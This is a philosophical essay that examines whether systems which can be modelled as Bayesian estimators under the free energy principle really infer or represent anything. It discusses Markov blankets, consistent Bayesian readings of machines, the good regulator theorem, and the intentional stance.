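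The change also allows for memory. A person who looks at a cup and then shuts their eyes still knows where it is. The older condition would rule this out, because the internal states cannot contain information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and the person's eyes and muscles no longer carry any trace of the cup's position. Memory is possible under the new condition because the blanket's history includes the moment when they looked.

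The gap between average and actual states remains, in a new form. For each blanket path, the most likely internal path encodes a belief about external paths, but the actual path of a noisy system will stray from it. Friston and colleagues point out that "conservative" particles, which have no random fluctuations, always follow the most likely path, and they suggest that sufficiently large things are like this. The actual internal states of such things do carry the estimate. This doesn't favour minds, because random fluctuations matter less in a boulder than in a nerve cell, which makes the boulder a better candidate for carrying an estimate in its actual states.

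The equations describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment. They are exact if the system is linear, but accurate only over short periods if it is not.

Recent papers use different versions of the principle. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of the technical criticisms stem from the older focus on static blankets, and that paths let the theory cover flames and organisms, whose boundaries move. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also defines independence relative to blanket paths. But *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a physics review, still presents the steady-state version, with a blanket of momentary states and a synchronisation map between them. Appealing to "the mathematics of the free energy principle" is therefore ambiguous, and Aguilera and colleagues' objections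 apply to one version much more than to the other.

### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false if it means that any boundary is enough, as the device with the unused heat sensor shows. It is true of the still large class of systems that have a synchronisation map, if it refers to their average internal states or to actual states with little noise. Defenders of the estimation claim could even give up the blanket and rely on covariation alone. But the posterior given the blanket would then no longer be the best estimate available, because the internal states might contain further information about the outside.

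None of this determines which estimate of the world to assign to a particular internal state. The synchronisation map assigns an external state of 1.5 to an internal state of 3, while the best rule for someone who sees only the interior assigns 1.2. Both rules are estimators, and both follow from the same joint distribution. The recognition model built on the synchronisation map is one interpretation map, a function that assigns a belief to each physical state. The system would behave the same way if we chose the other rule.

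## When a system can be read as a Bayesian reasoner, and how many readings it allows

Premise 2, that we can model anything coupled to its surroundings as estimating them, is nearly empty if every function of the data counts as an estimator. It becomes a substantive claim if the estimates must also change sensibly with the evidence. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain and then sees black clouds should raise that figure. If a system's states are beliefs, the way it moves between them should look like learning. This requirement might also narrow down the interpretation maps, and so favour one of the two rules that assigned 1.5 and 1.2 to the same internal state.

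Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, turn the requirement into an exact condition on physical systems.

### Beliefs that update as they should

A Bayesian reading starts with a machine, which consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and input. An interpretation map assigns each state a belief, which is a probability distribution over some hypotheses. A model gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. Only the machine is physical, and an observer supplies the interpretation map and the model.

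Call a choice of interpretation map and model a reading. A reading is consistent if, whenever the machine can pass from state y to state y′ on receiving input s,

belief(h | y′) = belief(h | y) × model(s | h) / expected(s | y)

for every hypothesis h. The last term, expected(s | y), is how probable the input was according to the belief in state y. We get it by adding up belief(h | y) × model(s | h) over all the hypotheses. The formula is just Bayes' theorem, with the prior attached to the old state and the posterior to the new one. Once the observer has fixed the model and the belief in state y, the belief in the next state is no longer a free choice.

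This version assumes the hidden quantity stays the same. In a more general version, called filtering, the model also describes how the quantity changes, as a navigator's model of a moving ship would.

The condition does not refer to the environment, so a reading can be consistent and still badly wrong about the world. For example, we might read a machine as assuming that its inputs are independent coin tosses when they strictly alternate. The synchronisation map does depend on the environment, because theorists derive it from the joint distribution of the system and its actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues find that the free energy principle supplies an interpretation map of roughly the right form, but they do not know whether it obeys any consistency condition. An estimate can be right on average at each moment without updating as the evidence requires.

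The condition also allows the new state to have any belief if the belief in state y gives the input zero probability, because Bayes' theorem then does not define an updated belief. The paper describes a three-state machine that starts undecided between two hypotheses and becomes certain of one of them after a single input. If the opposite input then arrives, the machine can jump to another state at random and still be read as a Bayesian reasoner. The paper mentions stricter definitions that would deal with this, but leaves them for later work.

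### Machines with only trivial readings

Every machine has at least one consistent reading. We can assign the same belief to every state and use a model in which the inputs give no information about the hypotheses. This reading is trivial because the belief does not depend on the machine's state.

Some machines allow only trivial Bayesian readings. Consider an indicator with two states, Hot and Cold, that receives the inputs "warm" and "cool". After a warm input it goes to Hot 99% of the time and to Cold 1% of the time, and after a cool input these probabilities are reversed. Suppose a warm input arrives, and the reading had given it a nonzero probability. The indicator may end up in either state, but the evidence is the same in both cases, so the reading must assign the same posterior belief to Hot and Cold, which makes it trivial.

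Virgo and colleagues prove that, for any finite machine, if every state can follow every other under every input, only trivial readings are consistent. The result does not depend on the probabilities, so an indicator that errs once in a million times allows only trivial readings, just like one that errs half the time.

This seems too harsh. The indicator's state is excellent evidence of the last input, so it easily satisfies premise 1. It fails the consistency condition only because a slip leaves it with a belief that the evidence did not support, and we should expect a nerve cell to slip occasionally. Virgo and colleagues think that similar conditions should exist for approximate inference. The free energy principle would presumably need one of these, since most of the systems it describes are noisy. We would then have to decide how far a system may depart from Bayes' theorem before we stop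 reading it as a reasoner.

### The counting machine

Other machines allow many readings. One machine in the paper keeps two counts, (i, j). Each + input adds one to the first count, and each − input adds one to the second. If the machine starts at (1, 1) and receives +, +, +, −, it ends at (4, 2).

We can read it as estimating the unknown bias of a coin, where h is the chance of +. Let the state (1, 1) stand for a uniform prior over h. By Bayes' theorem, each + multiplies the density at h by h, and each − multiplies it by 1 − h. After three of the first and one of the second, the density is proportional to

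h³ × (1 − h)

This distribution is Beta(4, 2), with mean 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. In general, the state (i, j) stands for Beta(i, j). Each extra + multiplies the density by h, so the reading always stays consistent.

Alternatively, we can read the same machine as deciding between two coins, one with a 0.75 chance of + and the other with a 0.25 chance. Let (1, 1) now stand for even odds. Each + is three times as likely from the first coin as from the second, so it multiplies the odds on the first coin by 3, and each − divides them by 3. If k is the first count minus the second, the odds are 3ᵏ to 1, and

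confidence in the first coin = 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ)

At (4, 2), k is 2 and the confidence is 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%. (The formulas printed in the paper's appendix contain a few slips, but both readings follow from Bayes' theorem as above.)

The readings differ in more than wording, as a few states show:

| State | Inputs since (1, 1) | Estimated chance of + | Confidence in the 0.75 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 0.50 | 50% |
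| (2, 1) | one + | 0.67 | 75% |
| (4, 2) | three +, one − | 0.67 | 90% |
| (14, 12) | thirteen +, eleven − | 0.54 | 90% |

On the second reading, (4, 2) and (14, 12) are the same belief, and a fair coin has zero probability. On the first reading, the two pairs are quite different beliefs, because the longer run of inputs is strong evidence that the coin is nearly fair.

The system allows more than two readings. We could attach any prior to (1, 1) and multiply it by h or 1 − h for each input. The state records how many times to multiply by each, so every prior gives a consistent reading. One of these is the prior of someone who is certain that the coin is fair and learns nothing from any number of tosses. The hypotheses could also be about something other than coins, such as whether a factory in Leeds or one in Lyon made the device sending the inputs, if in the observer's model Leeds devices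 send + 75% of the time and Lyon devices 25%.

Some readings are still ruled out. The paper also describes a simpler machine that stores only the difference k. A + followed by a − returns it to its starting state, so the two inputs together must leave every belief unchanged. They multiply the probability of a coin with bias h by h × (1 − h), so this product must be the same for every coin under consideration. It is 0.1875 for both the 0.75 coin and the 0.25 coin, but 0.25 for a fair coin. We therefore cannot consistently read the simpler machine as deciding between a 0.75 coin and a fair coin, or as estimating an unknown bias from a uniform prior. We can read it as deciding between a 0.9 coin and a 0.1 coin, in which case the state k = 2 means 99% confidence instead of 90%.

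Virgo and colleagues conclude that we can test empirically whether a given reading is consistent, because we can measure how a machine moves between states. However, the machine's dynamics do not determine which of the consistent readings is correct. Premise 2 therefore holds in a weaker form. We can often model a system as estimating something, in a fairly demanding sense, but being able to do so does not determine what the system estimates or how confident it is.

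### The good regulator theorem

These machines only receive inputs. A living thing also acts, and one might expect that it can control its surroundings only if it has got something right about them. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, thought they had proved this. They expected the theorem to give neuroscience a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates survival would have to model the environment.

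In their setup, events in a system and actions by a regulator jointly determine an outcome. At an airport, the system events could be the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and the actions would be those of the control tower. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as low as possible. (By this measure alone, a tower that reliably crashed every plane would do as well as one that landed them all.)

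The proof begins by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same system event with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less spread out. For instance, moving from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 would lower the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. But an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible, so all the actions it takes in response to a given event must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one of these actions and drop the others without changing the outcome. The resulting regulator's action is a function of the system event, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

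This is much weaker than the title claims. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". More seriously, a function from events to actions need not be much of a model. If the same action is best in every situation, a regulator that always performs it satisfies the theorem, much as the painted thermometer satisfies the definition of an estimator. The proof also assumes that the regulator responds to the system event itself. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator that only copied the event would count as a model of it, and that the theorem gives no reason to think a regulator reconstructs anything internally.

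The stronger interpretation still appears in recent work. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts that the theorem establishes the need for internal models and objects only that having one is not enough for consciousness. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more careful. It distinguishes using a predictive model to describe an organism's behaviour from claiming that the organism is organised around an internal predictive model, and treats the latter claim as an empirical question.

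Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store something like a belief. Suppose someone sees a weather chart in the morning but cannot keep it, and in the afternoon a bookmaker offers them one of many possible bets on rain. If two charts imply different chances of rain, say 55% and 65%, some bet is worth taking after one but not the other, so the person must remember them differently. They don't need to distinguish between charts that imply the same chance. A person who bets optimally and stores as little as possible therefore stores exactly the posterior probability of rain, in some encoding.

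I find this a much more convincing link between success and belief than the original theorem. It also covers far fewer systems. Neither the bottle of water nor a thermostat faces an open-ended range of decisions.

The internal model principle is control theory's relative of the good regulator theorem. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), it holds that under suitable hypotheses, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find some of these hypotheses very strong. One is that the controller stops relying on its inputs once it has reached its target. A controller that has to keep correcting for noise cannot do this. Another, which they find hard to motivate, is that each state of the environment eventually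 corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

A street lamp on a timer roughly illustrates a controller with an internal model, since its clock keeps pace with day and night without sensing light. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues prove that such a controller also has a consistent reading as a reasoner whose beliefs change with time but never in response to an input. They also note that their definition of a model has trivial instances. If two parts of a system do not interact, each counts as a model of the whole, even though knowing the state of one does not help to work out the state of the other.

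### The doorstop and the detective

In their 2025 paper on embodied agents, Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem, that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. The beliefs here are sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. For example, someone who believes that the culprit is the butler or the cook has narrowed the suspects to those two but has no view on which is more likely.

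They begin with an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. They call this collection a regulating set.

A simple thermostat shows how the beliefs arise. It has two states, On and Off, and the room warms by one degree a minute while the thermostat is On and cools by one degree a minute while it is Off. Each minute the thermostat registers the new temperature. It goes On at 19 degrees or below, goes Off at 21 or above, and otherwise stays as it was. Once the room is at 19 degrees with the heating on, the pair repeats the same four combinations indefinitely:

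On at 19 → On at 20 → Off at 21 → Off at 20 → On at 19

If the observer wants the room between 19 and 21 degrees, these four combinations form a regulating set. To find the belief that goes with a thermostat state, we list the temperatures that occur with that state in the set. On then means "the room is at 19 or 20", and Off means "the room is at 20 or 21".

These beliefs update as they should. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and had just heated it would expect it to be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21, the thermostat switches to Off, which stands for the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. That belief includes the true temperature but is less precise than the sensor reading. The definition permits this because it allows a reasoner to forget information.

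The general proof works in the same way. Suppose the environment is in one of the states that the agent's belief allows. Then the pair of agent and environment states is in the regulating set. Because the pair never leaves that set, the next environment state must be one that the agent's next belief allows. The regulating set also lies inside the good set, so in every state the agent can be read as believing that its goal is met. Conversely, if the agent's beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met, the agent is a good regulator.

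The theorem needs hardly any assumptions, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is not obvious. It is also general enough to apply to systems whose beliefs are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. That belief never changes, whatever happens to the door. By contrast, the model we attribute to a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects would track what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues think that most interesting systems fall between these two extremes, depending on how closely the systems are "intertwined" with their surroundings, but they do not yet have a measure of this.

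The doorstop has a model in the sense of the theorem, and they accept this, adding that it may not be a good idea to take the interpretation seriously. That caution is sensible, but it means we cannot use the theorem to identify which systems have models in any sense worth caring about. A system can have beliefs of this kind without regulating anything. They can be derived from any set of combined system and environment states that the pair never leaves, including the set of all possible combinations. If we use that set, every state of every system counts as a belief that the environment could be in any state.

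Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that an observer has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. In the thermostat example, if the observer would accept anything from 17 to 23 degrees, the original four combinations are still a regulating set. But so is a larger set, on which On means "somewhere from 17 to 22" and Off means "somewhere from 18 to 23". The thermostat and the room have not changed, but the beliefs attributed to the thermostat are much vaguer under the larger set. This is why Virgo and colleagues hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. They discuss ways of removing the observer, such as ranking the choices by some numerical measure or giving priority to the goal of staying in existence, but do not carry any of them out.

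### Why behaviour does not settle what a system believes

The complete class theorem in statistics seems to suggest that we might discover a system's beliefs by watching how well it chooses. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. *On Experiments* (2025) gives the theorem's simplest form, in which a rule is admissible exactly when it minimises expected loss for some prior. Even a rule that always guesses that a room is at 20 degrees is admissible, and the prior in that case is certainty that the room is at 20 degrees.

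*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches the geometry behind the theorem. Suppose the room can have only two temperatures. Each rule is then a point on a graph whose axes are its expected loss at one temperature and its expected loss at the other. Choosing between two rules by tossing a coin, biased as needed, can give any point on the line between them, so the region of available rules has no dents. An admissible rule lies on the region's lower left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives weights for the two losses such that this rule minimizes their weighted sum, and those weights are a prior.

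The general theorem holds only under certain conditions. Abraham Wald, who proved the first version in the 1940s, assumed a compact range of possible truths (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its endpoints). *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts that he also assumed a strong form of continuity. The conditions matter even for the thermometer. If the temperature could be any number, the plain average of the readings is admissible but is not the best rule for any genuine prior.

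Where the theorem does apply, it shows that a sensible rule gives the same answers as some Bayesian would. This is weaker than it may sound, because it usually gives the same answers as many different Bayesians would. The expected loss of an action is a sum over the possible truths of

prior × likelihood × loss

The prior and the loss affect decisions only through their product, so we can raise one and lower the other to compensate without changing any decision. Suppose two people are deciding whether to throw away a wild mushroom. The first thinks that 1% of such mushrooms are poisonous, and counts eating a poisonous one as 990 times worse than wasting a good one. The second thinks that half are poisonous, but counts eating one as only 10 times worse. For the first person, the products are 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 for eating a poisonous mushroom and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for wasting a good one. For the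 second, they are 5 and 0.5. The ratio is 10 to 1 in both cases, so each person eats the mushroom only if the evidence favours its being safe by more than 10 to 1. They will therefore make the same choice about every mushroom, although they disagree about how common poisonous ones are.

Offering more varied choices does not help unless we know something about what the chooser values. We can infer a person's probabilities from the afternoon bets on rain only if money is worth the same to them in wet weather as in dry. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make the general point that we cannot infer preferences from behaviour without knowing the beliefs behind it, or beliefs without knowing the preferences.

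They give an example of an agent that needs to succeed only once. Its first move has a 90% chance of succeeding, which puts it in place X. If the move fails, it ends up in place Y. It cannot sense which place it is in. In X a second success would require action A, and in Y a first success requires action B. The agent should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing left to gain. An observer could describe it as 90% confident that it is in X but indifferent to what happens there, or as certain that it is in Y, and either description would fit everything it does.

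### Dennett's stance and real patterns

Much of this work is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the intentional stance towards something when we explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. We take the physical stance when we explain its behaviour through its physical workings. These are ways of approaching a system, so we can take both towards the same one.

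McGregor and colleagues partially formalise the intentional stance, using only a system's outward behaviour. They attribute beliefs and a goal to a system by imagining an environment and a signal of success for which the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding. Every system has at least one such description, because we can imagine an environment in which it would succeed whatever it did.

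McGregor and colleagues prove that a system's behaviour is the only best way to reach some goal exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. For any such system, we can imagine a world in which the slightest departure from what it actually does means permanent failure. In such a world, even a stone succeeds only by lying still, so being the only best way to reach some goal doesn't set the behaviour of genuine agents apart. The mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), accordingly questions whether one can tell agents from other systems by behaviour at all.

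They also acknowledge that the formalism leaves out an important part of Dennett's view. Dennett thinks that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others, and he reserves the name "intentional systems" for those where it is useful. Attributing to the stone a belief that it must lie still or perish is consistent, but we learn nothing new from it. With the detective, the stance is close to indispensable, because we can predict where the detective will go next from what they have found out, but would have no chance of doing so from the physics of their brain.

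Virgo and colleagues, citing Dennett's idea of real patterns in their 2025 paper, hold that taking the stance is optional but the patterns in a system's dynamics that make a reading possible are a real property of the system. They are right, and a defender of the estimation claim might appeal to this, but the reality of a pattern does not establish that the system represents any particular content. For example, no observer can consistently read the machine that stores only the difference k as deciding between a 0.75 coin and a fair one. Yet the pattern that rules out this reading is equally compatible with reading the machine as 90% confident in one coin or as 99% confident in another.

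Productivity also gives us no reason to prefer either reading of the counting machine, since anyone who knows the counts can predict everything the machine will do without using either one. Suppose, though, that the counter were part of a larger device that acted only on the difference between the counts, so that it always did the same thing at (4, 2) as at (14, 12). We would then have some reason to prefer the two-coin reading, on which those states are the same belief, though the mushroom problem would still prevent us from fixing the exact degree of confidence. In the 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues suggest that a designer's intentions or a history of natural selection might also favour one reading over another. Facts like these lie outside the machine's own dynamics, and the consistency condition does not use them.

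## Whether being modelled as an estimator makes a system one

Premise 3 is that whatever can be modelled as an estimator is an estimator. This is in doubt only if "estimator" is used in the demanding sense. The premise then means that any system we can model as inferring something really does infer it.

The standard counterexample is a planet. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be on a given date has to solve Kepler's equation:

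M = E − e × sin(E)

In Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, M is the share of the orbit's period that has passed since Mars was closest to the sun, expressed as an angle. E is another angle, which fixes the planet's position, and e measures how elongated the orbit is (about 0.093 for Mars). No simple formula gives E, so astronomers guess and then correct the guess. If M is 1 radian, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.078 and then to 1.082, after which the first three decimals stop changing. Mars's motion satisfies the equation without Mars guessing or correcting anything.

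Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept this, and regard it as a truism that a system need not calculate its own trajectory. Defenders of premise 3 therefore have to explain how fitting an estimator model differs from fitting Kepler's equation. Saying that an estimator's states carry information about something else doesn't explain the difference, because the position of Mars also carries excellent information about the date.

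### From a description to a mechanism

One diagnosis of why premise 3 seems plausible comes from van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, a doctoral thesis that includes *Living models or life modelled?* as a chapter. It finds the following pattern of argument in the literature on the free energy principle:

1. Organisms do X.
2. The mathematical term x describes X.
3. x is equivalent to y, and y is equivalent to z.
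4. Therefore organisms do X by means of z.

The main example for the thesis comes from Friston's 2013 paper. Organisms keep their sensory states from dispersing, which we can describe as keeping the entropy of those states low. Under certain assumptions, this entropy equals the long-term average of surprisal, and low surprisal is the same as high evidence for a Bayesian model. The paper concludes that organisms use their sensations to infer the state of the outside world. Even if every equivalence holds, the mathematics shows only that we can describe what organisms do in any of these ways, and doesn't establish which description is the mechanism.

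Van Es accepts that the statistical relations between organism and environment are real, just as the relation between a tree's rings and its age is real. On this view, the model that captures those relations belongs to the scientist. Meteorologists' models predict the weather, and nobody explains their success by supposing that the weather uses them. An organism could still use the model that predicts it, but we would need a reason beyond the model's predictive success to think so.

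A second argument in the thesis is less convincing. Its premise is that scientific models either represent their targets or are useful because of the social practice of science. Covariation alone is not representation, and bacteria have no scientific practice. The conclusion is that whatever a bacterium has is not a model. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, replies that this confuses two meanings of "model". A generative model is just a joint probability distribution, and it doesn't have to fit a philosophical account of scientific models. Many philosophers also deny that scientific models must represent.

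This reply succeeds, but it doesn't support premise 3. If having a generative model only means that a certain probability distribution describes the system, then having one is no evidence that the system infers anything.

### What the equations leave open

Andrews has a different objection to concluding from the mathematics that a system performs inference. On this account, a scientific model consists of a structure and the scientist's interpretation of it, called a construal. In 1910 the chemist Alfred Lotka proposed equations for chemicals that catalyse their own production. In 1926 the mathematician Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when the First World War stopped most of the fishing. The two models had the same structure, and only the construal made one about chemicals and the other about fish.

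Free energy has a similar history. The physicist Richard Feynman used a method of minimising free energy in which the quantity was physical. Machine learning researchers borrowed the method in the 1990s and kept the name, but their free energy is purely statistical. Likewise, the "temperature" of a search procedure is a numerical setting, not a physical temperature.

Andrews concludes that the free energy principle is a structure with no empirical content of its own. Theorists have used it to build models in which the brain represents the world and models in which it does not, and have combined it with both materialism and dualism. These models share the same mathematics, so we can't use it to determine which is right. Finding a generative model in a system is not much of a discovery either, because anyone who models a system with the principle has already assumed that the system's dynamics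 entail one.

Defenders of the free energy principle disagree about whether it is empty. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, argue that it comes with an interpretation as a model of self-organisation in open systems. They take its target to be general, as when a biologist models sexual reproduction without modelling any particular species. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, goes further, describing the principle as a scientific model whose content is a theory of how certain particles can represent.

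This is partly a dispute over what the name "free energy principle" refers to. If the principle includes the claim that particles can represent things, that claim is an addition to the equations and needs support that they don't provide.

Ramstead does offer some support. Under the maximum entropy principle, an observer should adopt the least committal probability distribution that fits what they know. According to the paper, we can always convert a model of a particle's beliefs into a maximum entropy model of the whole system's states, and this is the best model available given our knowledge. But if the two models are equivalent, we can also describe the same dynamics from the outside without attributing beliefs to the particle, so the equivalence gives us no reason to prefer the version with beliefs. And although the best model given our knowledge is the one we should use to form our own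 beliefs about the particle, this doesn't show that the particle believes anything.

### Boundaries in models and in the world

An estimator needs data, and in this literature the data arrive at the Markov blanket. Premise 3 therefore requires the blanket to belong to the system and not only to our model of it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that theorists have conflated two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is only a set of variables in a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains and rivers.

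Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Motor neurons in the spine fire if a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon below the knee or if the patient's brain sends a command to kick. In a network of causes and effects, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The hammer strike and the command both cause the neurons to fire, so the hammer strike belongs to the command's blanket.

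Suppose that a hammer strike and a command each have a 10% chance of occurring, independently, and that the neurons fire whenever at least one of them does. If we know only that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If we then learn that the hammer struck, the probability falls to 10%, and if we learn that it didn't, the probability rises to 100%. The hammer is therefore informative about the command even when we know the state of the neurons, so we can't leave it out of the blanket. Under Friston's classification, the doctor's hammer would then be one of the patient's sensory states.

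The blanket depends on which variables we include in the network. The hammer affects the neurons only through a signal from the stretched muscle, so if we add that signal, it replaces the hammer in the blanket. Adding it makes the network less crude, but there is always a more immediate cause to add. Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in the simulated "primordial soup" that Friston used in 2013 to show blankets forming spontaneously. The particles exert both Newtonian and electrochemical forces on each other, but Friston counts only the electrochemical ones as connections and takes the eight most densely connected particles as the interior. A different threshold for what counts as a connection would have given a very different network.

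Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that the distinction between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries is helpful but too sharp, and they propose a continuum. In another reply, Ramstead suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". The hammer example would then be less of a problem, because the blanket would no longer have to coincide with the patient's skin. But we would still need a way to decide which choice of variables shows what really tracks what.

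Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a blanket can be something other than a mere tool or a literal boundary. It can represent a real boundary indirectly, as a scale model represents a bridge. Somebody has to interpret the scale model too, and this doesn't make it arbitrary. That is a fair point, but an engineer can compare the scale model with the bridge. To find out whether the knee-jerk network puts the patient's boundary in the right place, we would have to consult anatomy, so the blanket itself can't establish where the boundary is.

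Bruineberg and colleagues also separate two research programmes that are easy to confuse. In "inference with a model", neuroscientists hypothesise that an organism uses a model of its surroundings, and they can test rival versions against brain recordings and eye movements. In "inference within a model", a theorist represents the organism and its surroundings as one network and looks for a blanket in it. The first programme makes a claim about what goes on in the organism that evidence could count against. Premise 3 would let us infer the same claim from the second programme without that evidence.

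### Idealisation and literal truth

The critics may have set the standard for literal truth too high. Kirchhoff and colleagues accuse them of a "literalist fallacy", concluding that a model is merely a useful instrument if its properties do not literally match those of its target. Scientific realists have never required an exact match. Galileo learned about real motion by considering planes without friction, and engineers learn the maximum efficiency of real heat engines from the Carnot engine, which is imaginary and perfectly reversible. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat variational free energy as a similar idealisation. Organisms do not literally minimise it, but because it is never lower than surprisal, studying how it falls in a model can show how real organisms avoid improbable states.

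This is a good criticism of anyone who rejects the models only because they idealise. It is less clear that it applies to the people named. Van Es accepts that the models capture real statistical relations, and mainly objects that the argument is missing a step. Bruineberg and colleagues likewise hold that realism about blankets needs an independent argument.

In any case, this kind of realism doesn't establish premise 3. An engineer can be a realist about the Carnot model without thinking that any actual engine is reversible. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that a model resembles its target only in some respects and to some degree. We would still need to know whether inference is one of the respects in which the model resembles the brain or one of its idealisations.

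They come closer to defending premise 3 when they quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who holds that a system literally performs approximate inference if its states approximate those it would have if it were computing exact inference. It doesn't have to compute anything with probability distributions. But Mars is always very near where it would be if it were solving Kepler's equation, so by the same standard Mars literally performs approximate orbital mechanics. The bottle of water would also qualify, because its temperature stays close to the value that, under the observer's rule, gives the right estimate of the air temperature. We can use "inference" this way, but then we can't use it to distinguish a system that infers from one that merely behaves as if it did.

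Friston describes Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) as concluding that we can attribute generative models and probabilistic inference to the brain only by idealising it. This is compatible with the earlier paper's realism, since a realist can accept that a good model contains idealisations. But it suggests that inference is one of those idealisations, as the frictionless plane is in mechanics.

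Friston replies in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that the description need not be an idealisation. Physicists can relate descriptions of one system at different scales, and each description can be exact at its own scale. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, but someone planning to land there needs to know about the craters. Friston holds that inference can likewise be an exact description of the brain's dynamics at the scale of whole populations of nerve cells. Particular theories of the brain do add approximations, but a brain that favours simple models might appear to make them too.

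Even if Friston is right about the scale, an exact description of nerve cell populations as performing inference wouldn't show whether they perform it. If the sun and Mars were the only bodies in the universe and obeyed Newton's laws, Kepler's equation would describe Mars's orbit perfectly, but Mars still wouldn't be solving the equation.

### A map of a map

Ramstead and colleagues reject the charge that they confuse the map with the territory. On their view, which they call "nested representationalism", the scientist has a model and so does the thing the scientist studies. The free energy principle is a map of things that themselves behave like maps. It would be a mistake to take a property of the scientist's map for a property of the territory, but not to say that some parts of the territory are maps.

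This is coherent, and neuroscience provides good examples of it. A researcher may write a software model to find out which model of a visual scene someone's brain is using. But distinguishing the two models doesn't show that the second one exists. A novelist can distinguish a fictional detective's notebook from the novel that describes it, even though the notebook doesn't exist. Nested representationalism answers the charge of confusion, but it assumes that the modelled system has a model, which premise 3 was supposed to establish.

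The 2022 paper also says that its inferential language should be read as "as if", while calling it "mathematically indisputable" that the systems it describes hold beliefs. These statements are consistent if "belief" means only a probability distribution, because a theorem can show that such distributions exist even if the system infers nothing. But the paper's conclusion about representation depends on the systems having beliefs in the philosopher's sense, and no theorem in this literature establishes that they do.

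Kirchhoff and colleagues notice a related tension in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, which describes its position as both instrumentalism and a "nuanced realism". They think nobody can hold both. But one could hold both by being an instrumentalist about the inference and a realist about the statistical relations, as van Es is. However, this combination gives up premise 3.

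### What literal inference would take

Some philosophers think the brain literally infers. In *Literal Perceptual Inference* (2017), Alex Kiefer defends a literal reading of theories that descend from Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who described perception as unconscious inference. Kiefer argues against two requirements that would rule it out. On Kiefer's account, inference need not be deliberate, since people often draw conclusions without noticing. It also need not operate on sentence-like structures, so a network of learned associations may be capable of inference.

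Both points are reasonable, and they remove some bad reasons for denying that brains infer. But inference in this full sense is a transition between states that have content, such as from "the street is wet" to "it has rained", so we can't show that a system infers in this sense until we have shown that its states represent something. The argument for the estimation claim goes from estimating to representing, so it would be circular if it relied on Kiefer's conclusion.

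Kiefer's *Psychophysical identity and free energy* (2020) instead considers how a brain might physically carry out variational inference. It proposes that the brain's thermodynamic free energy directly encodes its variational free energy. This restricts how nerve cells could encode probabilities, and requires a code in which populations of cells fire with some randomness. As Andrews points out, Kiefer carefully presents the work as the free energy principle combined with a further thesis about the identity of mind and brain. The further thesis, rather than the free energy principle itself, would make the inference literal, and it could be false.

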